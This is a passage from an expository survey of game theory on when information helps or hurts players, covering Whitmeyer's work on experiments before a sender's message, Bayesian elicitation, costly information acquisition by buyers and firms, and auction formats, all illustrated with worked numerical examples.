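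A player's signal can help the group even if it tells her nothing about the state. Suppose two partners each get 1 if they make the same choice in state 1 or different choices in state 2, and 0 otherwise. The states are equally likely, so without information they expect 1/2 whatever they do. Now each partner privately sees a coin. The coins show the same side in state 1 and different sides in state 2, but each coin alone is equally likely to show heads or tails in either state. If the partners label one choice "heads" and the other "tails" and each follows her own coin, they always get 1. If each instead had a separate signal that was right about the state 60% of the time, each would know more about the state, but they could expect only 0.6, with one partner following her signal and the other sticking to one choice.

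If one of the partners became an opponent who wanted the plan to fail, he could make his own random choice and hold the other to 1/2, with or without the coins. Gensbittel and colleagues prove that such joint information has no value in any zero-sum game.

In *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests*, Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya (2010) study signals that both inform players and correlate their actions. They compare information structures by the highest payoff each makes possible. The comparison depends on the kind of equilibrium, which reflects how far the players can communicate before they act. *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (2022) gives a criterion for teams in a certain class of problems. Structure A is at least as good for a team as structure B exactly when adding noise to each member's signals in A can produce B. The noise may come from a random source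 that all members share. Sharing this source gives the team no advantage, because at least one of its outcomes leads to a plan that is as good as the average.

### When everyone's best outcome is the same

Information can benefit all players even when their payoffs are not identical. Bruno Bassan, Olivier Gossner, Marco Scarsini and Shmuel Zamir give a more general condition in *Positive value of information in games*. A list of payoffs, one for each player, is *Pareto optimal* if no other achievable list gives someone more without giving someone else less. Their condition is that the game with the better information has only one Pareto optimal list. One outcome then gives every player the highest payoff she could get from any combination of plans.

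Suppose two friends, Anna and Ben, want to meet at a café or a museum. One of the two is closed, and each is equally likely to be. If they meet at the open one, Anna gets 10 and Ben gets 4. If only one of them goes there, Anna gets 3 or Ben gets 1. Anyone who goes to the closed one gets nothing. If they both know which is open, meeting there gives each of them the most they can get. Without that knowledge, the best they can do is agree on one place, which gives Anna 5 and Ben 2 on average.

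The result follows from the condition in two steps. An outcome that already gives every player the most she could get is an equilibrium, because nobody can gain by departing from it. Better-informed players can still use any plan they could have used with less information, so no equilibrium with less information gives anyone more. A lone decision maker has only one payoff to maximise, so she always satisfies the condition, and the result therefore includes Blackwell's comparison as a special case.

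Bassan and colleagues also prove a kind of converse. If the set of achievable payoffs is a convex polyhedron with more than one Pareto-optimal list of payoffs, then some game with those payoffs has an equilibrium with less information that one of the players strictly prefers to every equilibrium with more. But not every game that fails the condition is one in which information does harm. Osborne's game fails it because player 1 does best if player 2 chooses L, while an informed player 2 does best by taking the action that fits the state. Zero-sum games also fail it unless the outcome is fixed in advance, and in these games any information that helps one player hurts the other.

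In all these games, a player would gain nothing from being able to promise to ignore what she learns. In a zero-sum game, the payoff she can guarantee herself does not depend on what her opponent expects her to do. In the best equilibrium of a common-interest game, and in the outcome that Bassan and colleagues describe, she already gets as much as she could. In Osborne's game, by contrast, a binding promise to choose L would raise player 2's payoff from 0.3 to 2.

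## Finding facts before listening to an informed sender

An employer learns something about applicants from how long they chose to study, and an investor learns something about a company from how large a share the founder keeps. The applicant and the founder know more than the person making the decision, and their interests only partly match hers. Whitmeyer asks whether she gains by first finding out some facts herself for free, for example by testing applicants before they decide how long to study. He describes this as Ramsey's question moved from a decision problem to a communication game.

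### An experiment before the message

A *communication game* has a sender, who knows the state, and a receiver, who does not. A message is anything the sender does that the receiver can see, such as earning a university degree. In Whitmeyer's model, the players start with the same prior and then go through three steps.

1. An experiment produces a signal that both players see, and the receiver revises her belief.
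2. The sender, who knows the state, chooses a message.
3. The receiver sees the message, revises her belief again and chooses an act.

In an equilibrium, the receiver must choose a best act after every message, given what she then believes. Bayes' rule does not determine her belief after a message that the sender never sends in that equilibrium, so she may hold any belief there. If there are several equilibria, Whitmeyer uses the one that is best for the receiver, both with and without the experiment.

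The sender already knows the state, so he learns from the experiment only what the receiver now believes. For this reason, Whitmeyer considers his own question closer to Ramsey's than other work on games is. Only the receiver can learn about the state, and she faces an ordinary decision, except that the sender's message may become more or less informative after the experiment changes her belief.

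Let W(μ) be the receiver's payoff in the receiver-optimal equilibrium when the game begins at the belief μ. An experiment changes her expected payoff by the average of W over her posteriors minus W at the prior. This change is nonnegative for every prior and experiment if and only if W is convex. A lone decision maker's V is always convex, but W may not be, because an equilibrium that exists at one belief may not exist at another.

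### Where free facts never hurt

A communication game is *simple* if the receiver's payoff depends only on her act and the state, so the message matters to her only as information. A game is *cheap talk* if the sender's payoff does not depend on the message either. An employer who cares about talent but not about education plays a simple game, but it is not cheap talk because the applicant spends time and money on studying.

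Whitmeyer proves that in a simple game no experiment lowers the receiver's payoff if at least one of these conditions holds:

- there are at most two states;
- she has at most two acts, and there are at most three states;
- she has at most two acts, and there are at most two messages;
- she has at most two acts, and the game is cheap talk.

He also proves that an experiment can lower her payoff in some games of each of these kinds:

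- simple games with two acts, at least four states and at least three messages;
- simple games with at least three states, at least three acts and at least two messages;
- games that are not simple, with at least two states, two acts and two messages.

In simple games, only partial experiments can be harmful. If an experiment fully reveals the state, the receiver in such a game gets the highest possible payoff in every state and no longer needs the sender's message.

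### The proof for two states

When there are two states, the receiver's belief can be described by the probability of state 1. If some equilibrium reveals the state completely, it exists at every prior, so an experiment makes no difference. Whitmeyer shows that in all other cases, two messages are enough to give the receiver her highest equilibrium payoff.

The easiest case is an equilibrium in which the sender sends the same message in both states. The receiver learns nothing from the message and gets V at her prior. If she runs an experiment first, she gets at least V at her new belief, because in any equilibrium she does at least as well as she would by ignoring the message. By Good's theorem, the experiment therefore doesn't lower her expected payoff.

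Now suppose the sender randomises in both states. The listener's prior is 0.5, and the messages move her belief to 0.3 with probability 0.6 or to 0.8 with probability 0.4. A free experiment before hearing the message would move her belief from 0.5 to 0.6 with probability 0.8 or to 0.1 with probability 0.2.

When the receiver's probability of state 1 starts at 0.6, the sender can maintain the old equilibrium by changing how often he sends each message. One message moves the receiver's probability to 0.8 and the other moves it to 0.3. The sender raises the probability of sending the first message from 0.64 to 0.8 in state 1, and from 0.16 to 0.3 in state 2. The messages then still lead to 0.8 and 0.3, so the receiver responds as before. The sender is willing to make this change because he was indifferent between the messages.

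At 0.1 the sender cannot do this, because beliefs of 0.3 and 0.8 cannot average to 0.1. But the experiment has already made her surer of state 2 than any message did in the old equilibrium. Even if she learns nothing more from him, her final beliefs are as follows.

| Final probability of state 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often, without the experiment | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| How often, with the experiment | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

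She could reach the second distribution from the first by learning more whenever she ended up at 0.3. This extra information would move her to 0.1, 0.3 or 0.8 with probabilities 1/3, 8/15 and 2/15, which average to 0.3. The experiment and the later message together are therefore more informative, in Blackwell's sense, than the old message alone.

If the sender randomises in only one state, one of the two beliefs is 0 or 1, and the same argument applies. The argument works because, with two states, all beliefs lie on a line. A new belief is either between the two old ones, in which case the old equilibrium survives, or beyond one of them, in which case the receiver is better informed than before. With three states, beliefs fill a triangle, and a new belief can rule out the old equilibrium without being more extreme in any direction that helps the receiver.

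### Two acts

A different argument works if the receiver has only two acts, A and B. Suppose that in the old equilibrium the sender uses two messages, and the receiver chooses A after one and B after the other. If she is still willing to respond this way after an experiment, the old equilibrium survives. Otherwise, she now prefers the opposite act after one of the messages, say B after the message that used to lead to A. Always choosing B is then better for her than her old plan, and every equilibrium gives her at least as much as always choosing B.

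Whatever the experiment shows, she therefore gets at least what her old plan would give her at her new belief. That plan's payoff is linear in her belief, so its average over the experiment's possible results equals her payoff without the experiment.

In a cheap-talk game, the sender can replace all messages that lead to the same act with a single message, so two messages are enough. If there are three states and messages are costly, Whitmeyer finds one more kind of equilibrium to check, which uses three messages. Similar reasoning covers it.

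With four states and costly messages, the reasoning can fail. In Whitmeyer's example, the receiver chooses between acts A and B. B gives her 1 in states 1 and 2, while A gives her 1 in state 3 and 2 in state 4. Each act gives her 0 in the other states. State 1 has probability 1/3 and state 3 has probability 1/8, and an experiment can change only how the remaining 13/24 is divided between states 2 and 4.

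The sender always sends message 1 in state 1 and message 2 in state 2, because those messages are best for him whatever she does. He also sends message 2 in state 4, and he sends message 3 in state 3. She responds to message 2 with A if the probability of state 2 is at most 13/36. Above that, she would respond with B, but then the sender in state 3 would switch to message 2, which would give him 4 instead of 3. Whitmeyer shows that no remaining equilibrium is better for her than choosing B every time.

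If state 2 has probability 1/3, she gets 0.875. Suppose an experiment would change this probability to 7/24 or 9/24, with equal chances. At 7/24 the old equilibrium still holds and she gets about 0.958. At 9/24, which is above 13/36, she gets about 0.708. The average is about 0.833, which is less than 0.875, so she should refuse the experiment.

### Three states and three acts

A receiver with three acts can lose even if talk is cheap and the sender wants the same thing in every state. In this game the states are L, M and H (low, middle and high), and the same letters stand for their probabilities. The receiver chooses l, s or x, with these payoffs:

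| | l | s | x |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0 | 13/24 | 1 |
| M | 1 | 13/24 | 0 |
| H | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In every state, the sender's payoff is 0 if she chooses x and 1 if she chooses either of the other acts. Economists call such motives *transparent*. The prior for (L, M, H) is (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), and a free experiment would change it to (1/12, 1/4, 2/3) or (5/12, 1/4, 1/3), each with probability 1/2.

Whitmeyer finds the best equilibrium at each belief by solving a maximisation problem, but a shorter argument works. The receiver's best act is l whenever L is below 11/24, and L is at most 10/24 at all three beliefs. Her beliefs after the messages average to her belief before them, so at least one message must leave L below 11/24 and lead her to choose l. The sender can get 1 in every state by sending that message, so he never sends one that might lead to x.

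A message can then help the receiver only by leading her to choose s instead of l. This gains her 13/24 in L, but it costs her 11/24 in M and 1 in H. She would like to choose s in L alone, but if she knew that the state was L, she would choose x. The sender must therefore also send the s-message some of the time in M. She is willing to choose s after it if

13 × (probability of M and the s-message) ≥ 11 × (probability of L and the s-message).

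The best arrangement for her uses as little of M as this condition allows and none of H. For each unit of probability from L, the s-message needs 11/13 of a unit from M, and her gain is

13/24 − (11/13) × (11/24) = 2/13.

This can continue until the message has used up either all of L or all of M, so her payoff is

W = M + 2H + the smaller of 2L/13 and 2M/11.

The first two terms are what she would get from l without any message.

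| Belief (L, M, H) | Payoff from l alone | Gain from the message | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) | 1.2500 | 0.0385 | 67/52 ≈ 1.2885 |
| (1/12, 1/4, 2/3) | 1.5833 | 0.0128 | 83/52 ≈ 1.5962 |
| (5/12, 1/4, 1/3) | 0.9167 | 0.0455 | 127/132 ≈ 0.9621 |

At the prior, the sender always sends the s-message in L, never in H, and with probability 11/13 in M. If the experiment lowers the probability of L to 1/12, he does the same, except that the probability of sending it in M falls to 11/39. If the experiment raises the probability of L to 5/12, M is too unlikely for him to pool all of L with it under the s-message. He then always sends the s-message in M, but in L he sends it with probability only 39/55 and otherwise sends the message he uses in H.

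The average of the last two totals is 2195/1716, or about 1.2791, so the experiment lowers her payoff by about 0.009, which is less than one per cent. Without messages, she would choose l at all three beliefs, and the experiment would not change her average payoff, so the whole loss comes from the messages. If L turns out to be unlikely, the probability of M is higher than the s-message needs, and if L turns out to be likely, it is too low.

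The smaller of two linear quantities is concave, so she can gain in this game only from an experiment that sometimes leaves the probability of L above 11/24. A perfect experiment, for example, would raise her payoff to 1.5.

### A receiver who prefers one message

For games that are not simple, Whitmeyer alters a well-known example that In-Koo Cho and David Kreps published in 1987. A man in a restaurant is strong with probability m and otherwise a wimp. He orders beer or quiche, and the receiver sees his order and decides whether to fight him. His payoffs are:

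| | Beer, no fight | Beer, fight | Quiche, no fight | Quiche, fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Wimp | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

In the original game, the receiver gets 1 if she fights a wimp or leaves a strong man alone, and 0 otherwise. The game is simple and has two states, so free facts cannot hurt her. In Whitmeyer's version, the right decision is worth 2 to her if the man ordered quiche and still 1 if he ordered beer.

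If m is at least 1/2, then in her best equilibrium everyone orders quiche and she fights nobody, so her expected payoff is 2m. A strong man would rather have beer, but he orders quiche because she would assume that anyone who ordered beer was a wimp and fight him.

If m is below 1/2 and everyone ordered quiche, she would fight. A strong man would then do better by ordering beer even if she fought him for it. In equilibrium, strong men order beer, and wimps order it with probability m/(1 − m). Half of those who order beer are then strong, and she fights half the time, which makes a wimp indifferent between the two orders. Her expected payoff is

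2m × 1/2 + (1 − 2m) × 2 = 2 − 3m.

Suppose m is 1/2, and an experiment would move it up or down by the same amount with equal chances.

| Belief after the experiment | Her payoffs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no experiment) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.45 or 0.55 | 0.65 or 1.1 | 0.875 |
| 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.8 or 1.2 | 1 |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 1.1 or 1.4 | 1.25 |
| 0 or 1 | 2 or 2 | 2 |

Experiments that split her belief wider than 0.4 and 0.6 help her, and narrower splits hurt her. The least informative experiments hurt her most, with the loss approaching 0.25 as the two beliefs approach 1/2. Even the slightest bad news ends the equilibrium in which everyone orders quiche, and she learns almost nothing in return.

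This example depends on a questionable equilibrium. A wimp who orders quiche and avoids a fight gets 3, the most he can get, so he could only lose by ordering beer. A strong man could gain by ordering beer if that persuaded the receiver not to fight. Cho and Kreps argued that she should therefore take a man who unexpectedly orders beer to be strong. If she does, strong men will order beer, and the quiche equilibrium is no longer an equilibrium. When m is at least 1/2, the remaining equilibrium is one in which everyone orders beer and she gets m. Her payoff is then 2 − 3m for m below 1/2 and m otherwise, which is convex, so no experiment hurts her. This objection doesn't apply to the three-state game, because the sender uses every message he needs and already gets his highest payoff.

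### Who sees the result, and what the sender knows

The receiver loses from the experiment in the three-state game only because the sender also sees the result. If she learned it in secret, he would keep sending the s-message as often as he did at the prior. She would respond to that message with x when L turned out to be likely and with l when L turned out to be unlikely, and her expected payoff would rise from 1.288 to 1.353. The experiment is therefore worth about 0.064 to her in secret and −0.009 in public, which agrees with Neyman's result on secret information.

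In an intermediate case, the sender knows that the receiver has learned something but not what. If the receiver can choose from a continuous range of acts, a message changes her choice less the more she already knows. This has the same effect as a larger conflict of interest between them, so the sender reveals less. Ishida and Shimizu (2012), in *Can More Information Facilitate Communication?*, contrast this earlier finding with a case in which the receiver's prior knowledge leads the sender to reveal more.

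Whitmeyer's theorems also assume that the sender knows the state for certain. Chen (2012), in *Value of public information in sender–receiver games*, had already found that a more informative public signal need not raise the receiver's payoff, because the sender may transmit less. Her sender is only partly informed, so he learns from the public signal as well. This is why one of her examples can have only two states without contradicting Whitmeyer's theorem for two states.

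Messages that the receiver can verify raise a similar problem. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, consider senders who can disclose evidence. If disclosure is costly, better outside information can leave the receiver worse off. Under their conditions, this does not happen if concealing or falsifying the evidence is costly instead.

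The effect on the receiver depends on whose information improves. Whitmeyer (2023), in *A More Informed Sender Benefits the Receiver*, proves that if the sender's motives are transparent, giving him better information never lowers the receiver's payoff in either her best or her worst equilibrium. The sender's motives are also transparent in the three-state game, but there the receiver loses from an experiment that improves her own information.

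Whitmeyer leaves open whether the sender gains or loses from the experiment. His proofs treat the receiver as a decision maker with an unusual source of information, which does not describe the sender. In the three-state game, the sender gets 1 with or without the experiment. In the altered restaurant game, moving m from 1/2 to 0.45 or 0.55 lowers the man's expected payoff from 2.5 to 1.95, so both players lose.

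The sender can also gain when the receiver gets private information of her own. *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (2023) gives an example of this in which the sender cannot commit in advance to how he will communicate. If he can commit, as in *Bayesian persuasion*, extra information for the receiver can only harm him, because he could have provided it himself if it had been useful to him.

### Choosing how to observe the message

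A receiver may be able to avoid these losses by deciding in advance how much of the sender's message she will see. In *Bayesian Elicitation*, Whitmeyer (2019) lets her commit to seeing only a noisy report of the message. By Blackwell's theorem, a lone decision maker would gain nothing from this, but here the noise can induce the sender to reveal more.

In the original restaurant game, let m be 2/3. The receiver can't learn anything useful from the man's order, because if she fought only those who ordered quiche, wimps would order beer. She leaves everyone alone and gets a payoff of 2/3.

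Now suppose she can't see the order and relies on a waiter's advice. If the man orders beer, the waiter tells her not to fight. If he orders quiche, the waiter tells her to fight half the time. A wimp gets 2 from beer and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 from quiche, so he is willing to order quiche, while a strong man orders beer. The man is strong with probability 4/5 when the waiter tells her not to fight, and certainly a wimp when the waiter tells her to fight. She is happy to follow the advice in both cases, and her payoff rises to 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6.

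The receiver would have even more power if she could commit in advance to an act, or to a probability for each act, in response to every message. Whitmeyer proves that in simple games with two acts, this power gets her no more than choosing how to observe the message does. Suppose an intermediary recommends acts according to the best plan she could have committed to. If she wanted to disobey one recommendation, she would choose the same act every time. She could have committed to that from the start, so it can't be better than the best plan.

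An experiment never makes a receiver worse off if she can commit to a plan. The sender's incentives depend on the plan and on the state he knows, but not on the prior, so a plan that works at one prior works at all of them. Each plan gives her a payoff that is linear in her belief, and W is the highest of these payoffs at each belief, just as the walker's V was the higher of the payoffs from her two acts, so W is convex. Therefore, in simple games with two acts, free public facts never hurt a receiver who can choose how to observe the message, even with several senders.

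The four-state example shows the difference this makes. The trouble there arose when state 2 had a probability of 9/24. Suppose an intermediary now recommends B after message 1, A after message 3, and A with probability 5/8 after message 2. In state 3 the sender gets 3 from message 3 and only about 2.1 from message 2, so he no longer switches. The receiver gets about 0.807 at this belief instead of 0.708. Her average payoff with the experiment rises to about 0.883, which is more than the 0.875 she gets without it. (Whitmeyer gives 59/72, or about 0.819, for this belief, but the plan that yields this figure would make the sender in state 4 switch to message 1.)

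Recruitment agencies can play the waiter's part for employers, and a university can manage without an intermediary if its application form asks only for a range of test scores. Whitmeyer also cites experiments by Andreas Blume, Ernest Lai and Wooyoung Lim. In one, people were more truthful when an intermediary partly obscured their answers, although the noise could destroy more information than the extra honesty added. In another, a mediator led senders with different information to send different messages more often, and receivers did better.

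The February 2024 version of *Bayesian Elicitation* incorporates the 2020 paper on fact-finding and covers only the positive result for two acts. The January 2020 version also analyzes the game with three states and three acts, where Whitmeyer finds that the receiver gains nothing by choosing how to observe the message. The equilibria in the table above already give her the most she can get from any kind of noisy report, so the experiment still leaves her 0.009 worse off.

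She would have to commit to acts. The best plan is to choose s in state L and l in the other two states. The sender then always gets 1, so he has no reason to hide the state. Her payoff, M + 2H + 13L/24, is linear in her belief, so the experiment neither helps nor harms her. At the prior, her payoff is 133/96, or about 1.385. Without a binding commitment she would abandon this plan, because once the sender revealed L, she could get 1 from x instead of 13/24 from s.

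## Paying for information before a game

A lone decision maker has one price for an experiment, the most she would pay for it, but a player's price in a game depends on whether she learns openly or secretly. If she learns openly, it is her equilibrium payoff when the others know she is informed, minus her equilibrium payoff when they know she is not. If she learns secretly, it is what she gains by learning while the others keep their strategies the same. By Neyman's result, the price can be negative when she learns openly but never when she learns secretly.

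In the two-state game, player 2's open price is 0.3 − 2 = −1.7, so she would pay up to 1.7 to avoid learning the state. Her secret price is 3 − 2 = 1 if player 1 chooses B and 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 if he chooses T.

A player can also be willing to pay more for information when the other players know about the purchase than when it is secret. For example, a plumber who trains in secret gains little if customers hire only plumbers with a certificate.

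### When the other player expects the purchase

Suppose player 2 can pay c to learn the state. Player 1 knows c but cannot see whether she pays. He can, however, work out whether paying would be worth it for her.

Let b be the probability that he chooses B. If she does not learn the state, her best action is L, which gives her 2b + 0.2(1 − b). If she learns it, she gets 3b + 0.3(1 − b) before paying. The difference is her secret price:

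0.1 + 0.9b.

Take a cost between 0.1 and 1. If she were certain to buy, he would choose T, and the information would be worth only 0.1 to her, less than it costs. If she were certain not to buy, he would choose B, and the information would be worth 1, more than it costs. In equilibrium, then, both players must randomise, and each must be indifferent between two options. She is indifferent if 0.1 + 0.9b = c, which gives

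b = (c − 0.1)/0.9.

He is indifferent, as before, if she learns the state half the time. Because buying and not buying are equally good for her, her expected payoff is what she gets without buying:

0.2 + 1.8b = 0.2 + 2(c − 0.1) = 2c.

| Cost of learning | How often player 2 learns | Probability of B | Player 2's payoff | Player 1's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 0.05 | Always | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
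| 0.2 | Half the time | 0.11 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | Half the time | 0.44 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | Half the time | 0.89 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 1.1 | Never | 1 | 2 | 2 |

As long as the information costs between 0.1 and 1, halving the cost halves player 2's payoff. She would gain from a discount if player 1 did not know about it. If he does know, he chooses B less often, because he would otherwise expect her to buy the information more often. A tax that raised the cost from 0.5 to 1.1 would make both players better off, and nobody would pay it because she would stop buying the information.

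She could also avoid the problem by letting him see whether she has bought the information. She would then buy nothing and get 2. If the information costs 0.5, she should be willing to pay up to 1 to let him see this.

### Buyers who gain from dearer information

A buyer can gain from more expensive information for a different reason. In *Consumer-Optimal Disclosure with Costly Information Acquisition*, Ichihashi (2018) considers a seller who posts a price and a buyer who can then pay c to learn what the product is worth to her. Suppose its value to her is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and it is worth nothing to the seller. If learning the value is free, he charges 1/2 and sells half the time. On average, he earns 1/4 and she gains 1/8.

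If finding out costs her c, he can instead set a price low enough that she buys without checking. At a price p of at most 1/2, checking saves her from a bad purchase with probability p, and when it does, it saves her p/2 on average. Checking is therefore worth p²/2 to her, so she buys unchecked at any such price up to √(2c). Once c exceeds 1/32, √(2c) is more than 1/4, and he prefers a certain sale at that price to earning 1/4 on average.

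At that cost he charges 1/4, and she gains 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, twice as much as when information was free. Her gain is 1/8 − c below this threshold and 1/2 − √(2c) above it, until it reaches zero at a cost of 1/8. She benefits from a higher cost only if the increase takes her across the threshold. *Monopoly, Product Quality, and Costly Information* (2022) describes a seller who already has to leave the buyer some of the gains from trade to dissuade him from learning. As learning gets more expensive, the seller can leave him less, so the seller gains and the buyer loses.

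In Ichihashi's model, the seller lowers his price to keep the buyer from checking the product's value, and he has to lower it further when her source of information is better. Suppose she can pay 1/32 to read a review that gives the true value half the time and a random number otherwise. The seller can then charge about 0.43 without prompting her to read it. If the review is always right, he can charge only 0.25. The buyer is therefore better off when the review is accurate, even though she doesn't read it in either case.

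Shoppers who can judge the product for free may benefit as well. Suppose they make up a fifth of all shoppers, and checking costs the others 0.045. The seller charges 0.3, which stops the others from checking, and those who can judge for free gain 0.245 each on average. If every shopper could judge for free, the price would be 0.5 and their average gain would be only 0.125.

### Learning before seeing the price

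The results change if the buyer must learn before she sees the price. In *Learning Before Trading*, Ravid, Roesler and Szentes (2021) let her secretly choose any experiment, with more informative experiments costing more. They prove that as the cost approaches zero, the outcome approaches the worst equilibrium under free learning.

Albrecht and Whitmeyer (2023), in *Comparison Shopping*, work out a version in which the product is worth either 1 or 0 to the buyer. Suppose the two values are equally likely. When learning costs almost nothing, the seller charges almost 1, but the buyer does not learn exactly what the product is worth. Her estimates range from a to 1, and the probability that her estimate is at least p is a/p. Any price p in this range therefore earns the seller p × a/p = a. Her estimates must average 1/2, which requires

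a(1 − ln a) = 1/2,

so a is about 0.187.

If the seller charged noticeably less than 1, the buyer would find out the product's exact value, and he would then do better to charge 1. At a price close to 1, she has almost nothing to gain from knowing more. She buys only if her estimate is about 1, which happens with probability 0.187, even though the product is worth 1 to her half the time. If she learned its exact value for free, the seller would charge 1 and earn 0.5 instead of 0.187. She would get nothing in either case.

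A higher cost of learning helps both of them at first. Suppose she pays a fixed price k per unit of information, measured as Bertschinger and colleagues measured it in games. Albrecht and Whitmeyer's formulas then give these results.

| Price per unit of information, k | Seller's expected revenue | Buyer's expected payoff after costs |
|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
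| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.07 |

If information is expensive, the seller can expect the buyer to learn little, which makes moderate prices attractive to him. As k rises further, he charges close to 1/2, her average value for the product, and her payoff falls back towards zero.

Secrecy can have a similar effect on someone who gathers evidence to show to others. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) considers a sender who decides how much evidence to gather and then whether to disclose it. If nobody can see how much he gathered, even a tiny cost makes him gather very coarse evidence, and the outcome approaches the worst equilibrium with free evidence. If others can see it, he gathers and discloses nothing, whether evidence is free or has a tiny cost.

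Albrecht and Whitmeyer mainly study a buyer who chooses between two sellers. She learns only which product suits her better, and the sellers set their prices without seeing what she has learned. If information is expensive, she values one product more than the other by some amount λ. Choosing the better one gains her λ/2 compared with choosing at random. But each seller knows that some buyers prefer his product, and in equilibrium neither charges less than √2 λ, or about 1.41λ. If she could not learn at all, the products would look the same to her and competition would drive both prices to zero. When information is already expensive, a further increase in its cost therefore helps her, because it reduces λ. Albrecht and Whitmeyer state this result in their abstract and add that the effect reverses when information is cheap. Their introduction states the opposite for both cases, but the pricing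 formula for expensive information supports the abstract.

### Committing not to look

With a single seller, the buyer does much better if the seller can see how she plans to learn. Anne-Katrin Roesler and Balázs Szentes showed in 2017 that she should choose the same spread of estimates, from 0.187 to 1. Every price in that range earns the seller 0.187, so he is willing to charge the lowest one, at which she always buys. She gains 0.5 − 0.187 = 0.313 on average, whereas the same estimates gained her nothing when she learned secretly at almost no cost.

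Liu, Bernhardt and Câmara (2023), in *Extracting surplus by walking away from acquiring information*, show that she can do better still by committing not to look if the price is too high. If she has not looked, she will not pay more than 0.5. The seller therefore never charges more than that, and she can plan an experiment that would otherwise tempt him to do so. She removes all estimates from 0.5 up to 1 and makes an estimate of exactly 1 more likely. To keep the average at 1/2, she must also make low estimates more likely, so the seller can earn less at low prices. The lowest price in the range is now the solution to

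q[2 + ln(0.5/q)] = 0.5,

or about 0.159. The price falls by 15%, and her gain rises from 0.313 to 0.341, or about 9%. (Liu and colleagues give 15% for the gain as well.)

A buyer may not need to commit to an experiment in advance if information is costly. A house buyer has no reason to pay for an inspection if the price is so high that she would almost certainly refuse, or so low that she would buy anyway. Liu and colleagues find cases in which a buyer does better by seeing the price before she decides whether to pay for information than by committing to the best experiment in advance. In these cases the seller values the object more than the buyer does on average, so the buyer has to learn something before a sale makes sense.

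### When one purchase encourages another

If several players can buy information, the value of one player's purchase may depend on whether the others buy too. Consider two firms that set prices for competing products. If a firm charges p and its rival charges r, it sells D − p + r units, which cost nothing to produce. Demand D is equally likely to be 12 or 8, and each firm can secretly find out which.

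If neither firm knows D, both charge 10 and earn 100 on average. If only one firm learned D, it would charge 11 or 9 and earn an average of (121 + 81)/2 = 101, so the information is worth 1. If both firms know D, they charge 12 or 8 and earn an average of 104. A firm that gave up its information would charge 10 and earn an average of 100, so the information is worth 4. It is worth more when the rival also has it because the rival's price then moves with demand, which gives a firm more reason to move its own.

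If the information costs between 1 and 4, there are two equilibria in which neither firm randomises: both buy or neither does. At a cost of 2, each firm earns 102 if both buy and 100 if neither does, but neither would want to be the only one to buy.

The opposite happens if the firms choose outputs instead of prices. Suppose the market price is A minus total output, where A is equally likely to be 36 or 24. If neither firm knows A, each produces 10 and earns 100. A firm that secretly learned A would produce 13 or 7 and earn an average of (169 + 49)/2 = 109, so the information is worth 9. If both firms know A, they produce 12 or 8 and earn an average of 104 each. A firm that gave up its information would then earn 100, so the information is worth only 4. It is worth less because an informed rival produces more when demand is strong, which reduces how much the firm itself wants to produce.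 If the information costs between 4 and 9, exactly one firm buys it in any equilibrium without randomisation.

In 2009, Christian Hellwig and Laura Veldkamp showed that this pattern holds more generally. If players want to match each other's actions, each has more reason to learn what the others have learned. If they want to act differently, one player's purchase makes the same information less valuable to the rest. The motive to coordinate can therefore create several equilibria in a game that would have only one if the players' information were fixed.

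*Endogenous information acquisition in Bayesian games with strategic complementarities* (Amir and Lazzati, 2016) studies how much information players secretly buy if their actions are complementary, as the firms' prices were. Each player's best action rises with the others' actions and with the state, and a higher signal makes high values of both more likely. A more informative signal therefore helps a player predict both the others' actions and the state. She also trusts it more, so her actions become more extreme.

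Under the further condition that each additional unit of spending improves the signal by at least as much as the one before, the player buys either the best signal available or the worst. Suppose a price-setting firm pays in proportion to how far a signal's accuracy exceeds one half. If its rival knows nothing, a signal that is right three times out of four leads the firm to charge 10.5 or 9.5 and is worth 0.25. A perfect signal costs twice as much but is worth 1. Amir and Lazzati acknowledge that the condition is restrictive. With repeated measurements, each extra unit of spending often improves the signal by less than the one before, and a player might well buy a signal of intermediate quality.

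Players may also buy more or less information than is best for the group. Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2026), in *(In)efficiency in Information Acquisition and Aggregation through Prices*, find conditions for each in markets where traders acquire information before they trade. They show that, in general, no policy based only on market prices and individual trading volumes can correct both how much information traders acquire and how strongly they act on it.

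### How an auction's rules affect learning

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays her own bid. In a second-price auction, she pays the second-highest bid, so if she knows what the object is worth to her, her best strategy is to bid that amount. The two formats can give bidders different reasons to gather information before bidding.

Suppose first that two bidders' values are independent, and each believes the other's value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. In the second-price auction, each bids their value. A bidder who thinks the object is worth x wins with probability x and pays x/2 on average when she wins, so her expected gain is x²/2. In the first-price auction, each bids half their value. She again wins with probability x and pays x/2 when she wins, so her expected gain is the same.

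Suppose the bidder's estimate is 0.5 and she could secretly find out whether the true value is 0.25 or 0.75, which are equally likely. Her expected payoff would rise from 0.125 to (0.031 + 0.281)/2 = 0.156, so finding out is worth 0.031 in both first-price and second-price auctions. Mark Stegeman proved in 1996 that the two formats give the same incentives to learn if values are private and independent.

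The value of information about her rival depends on the type of auction. Suppose she knows that the object is worth 0.5 to her and could secretly learn his bid. In the second-price auction, this information is worth nothing because she would bid 0.5 anyway. In the first-price auction, she would otherwise bid 0.25, win half the time and expect a payoff of 0.125. If she knew his bid, she could bid just above it, always win and pay 0.25 on average, for an expected payoff of 0.25. Knowing his bid is therefore worth 0.125 to her.

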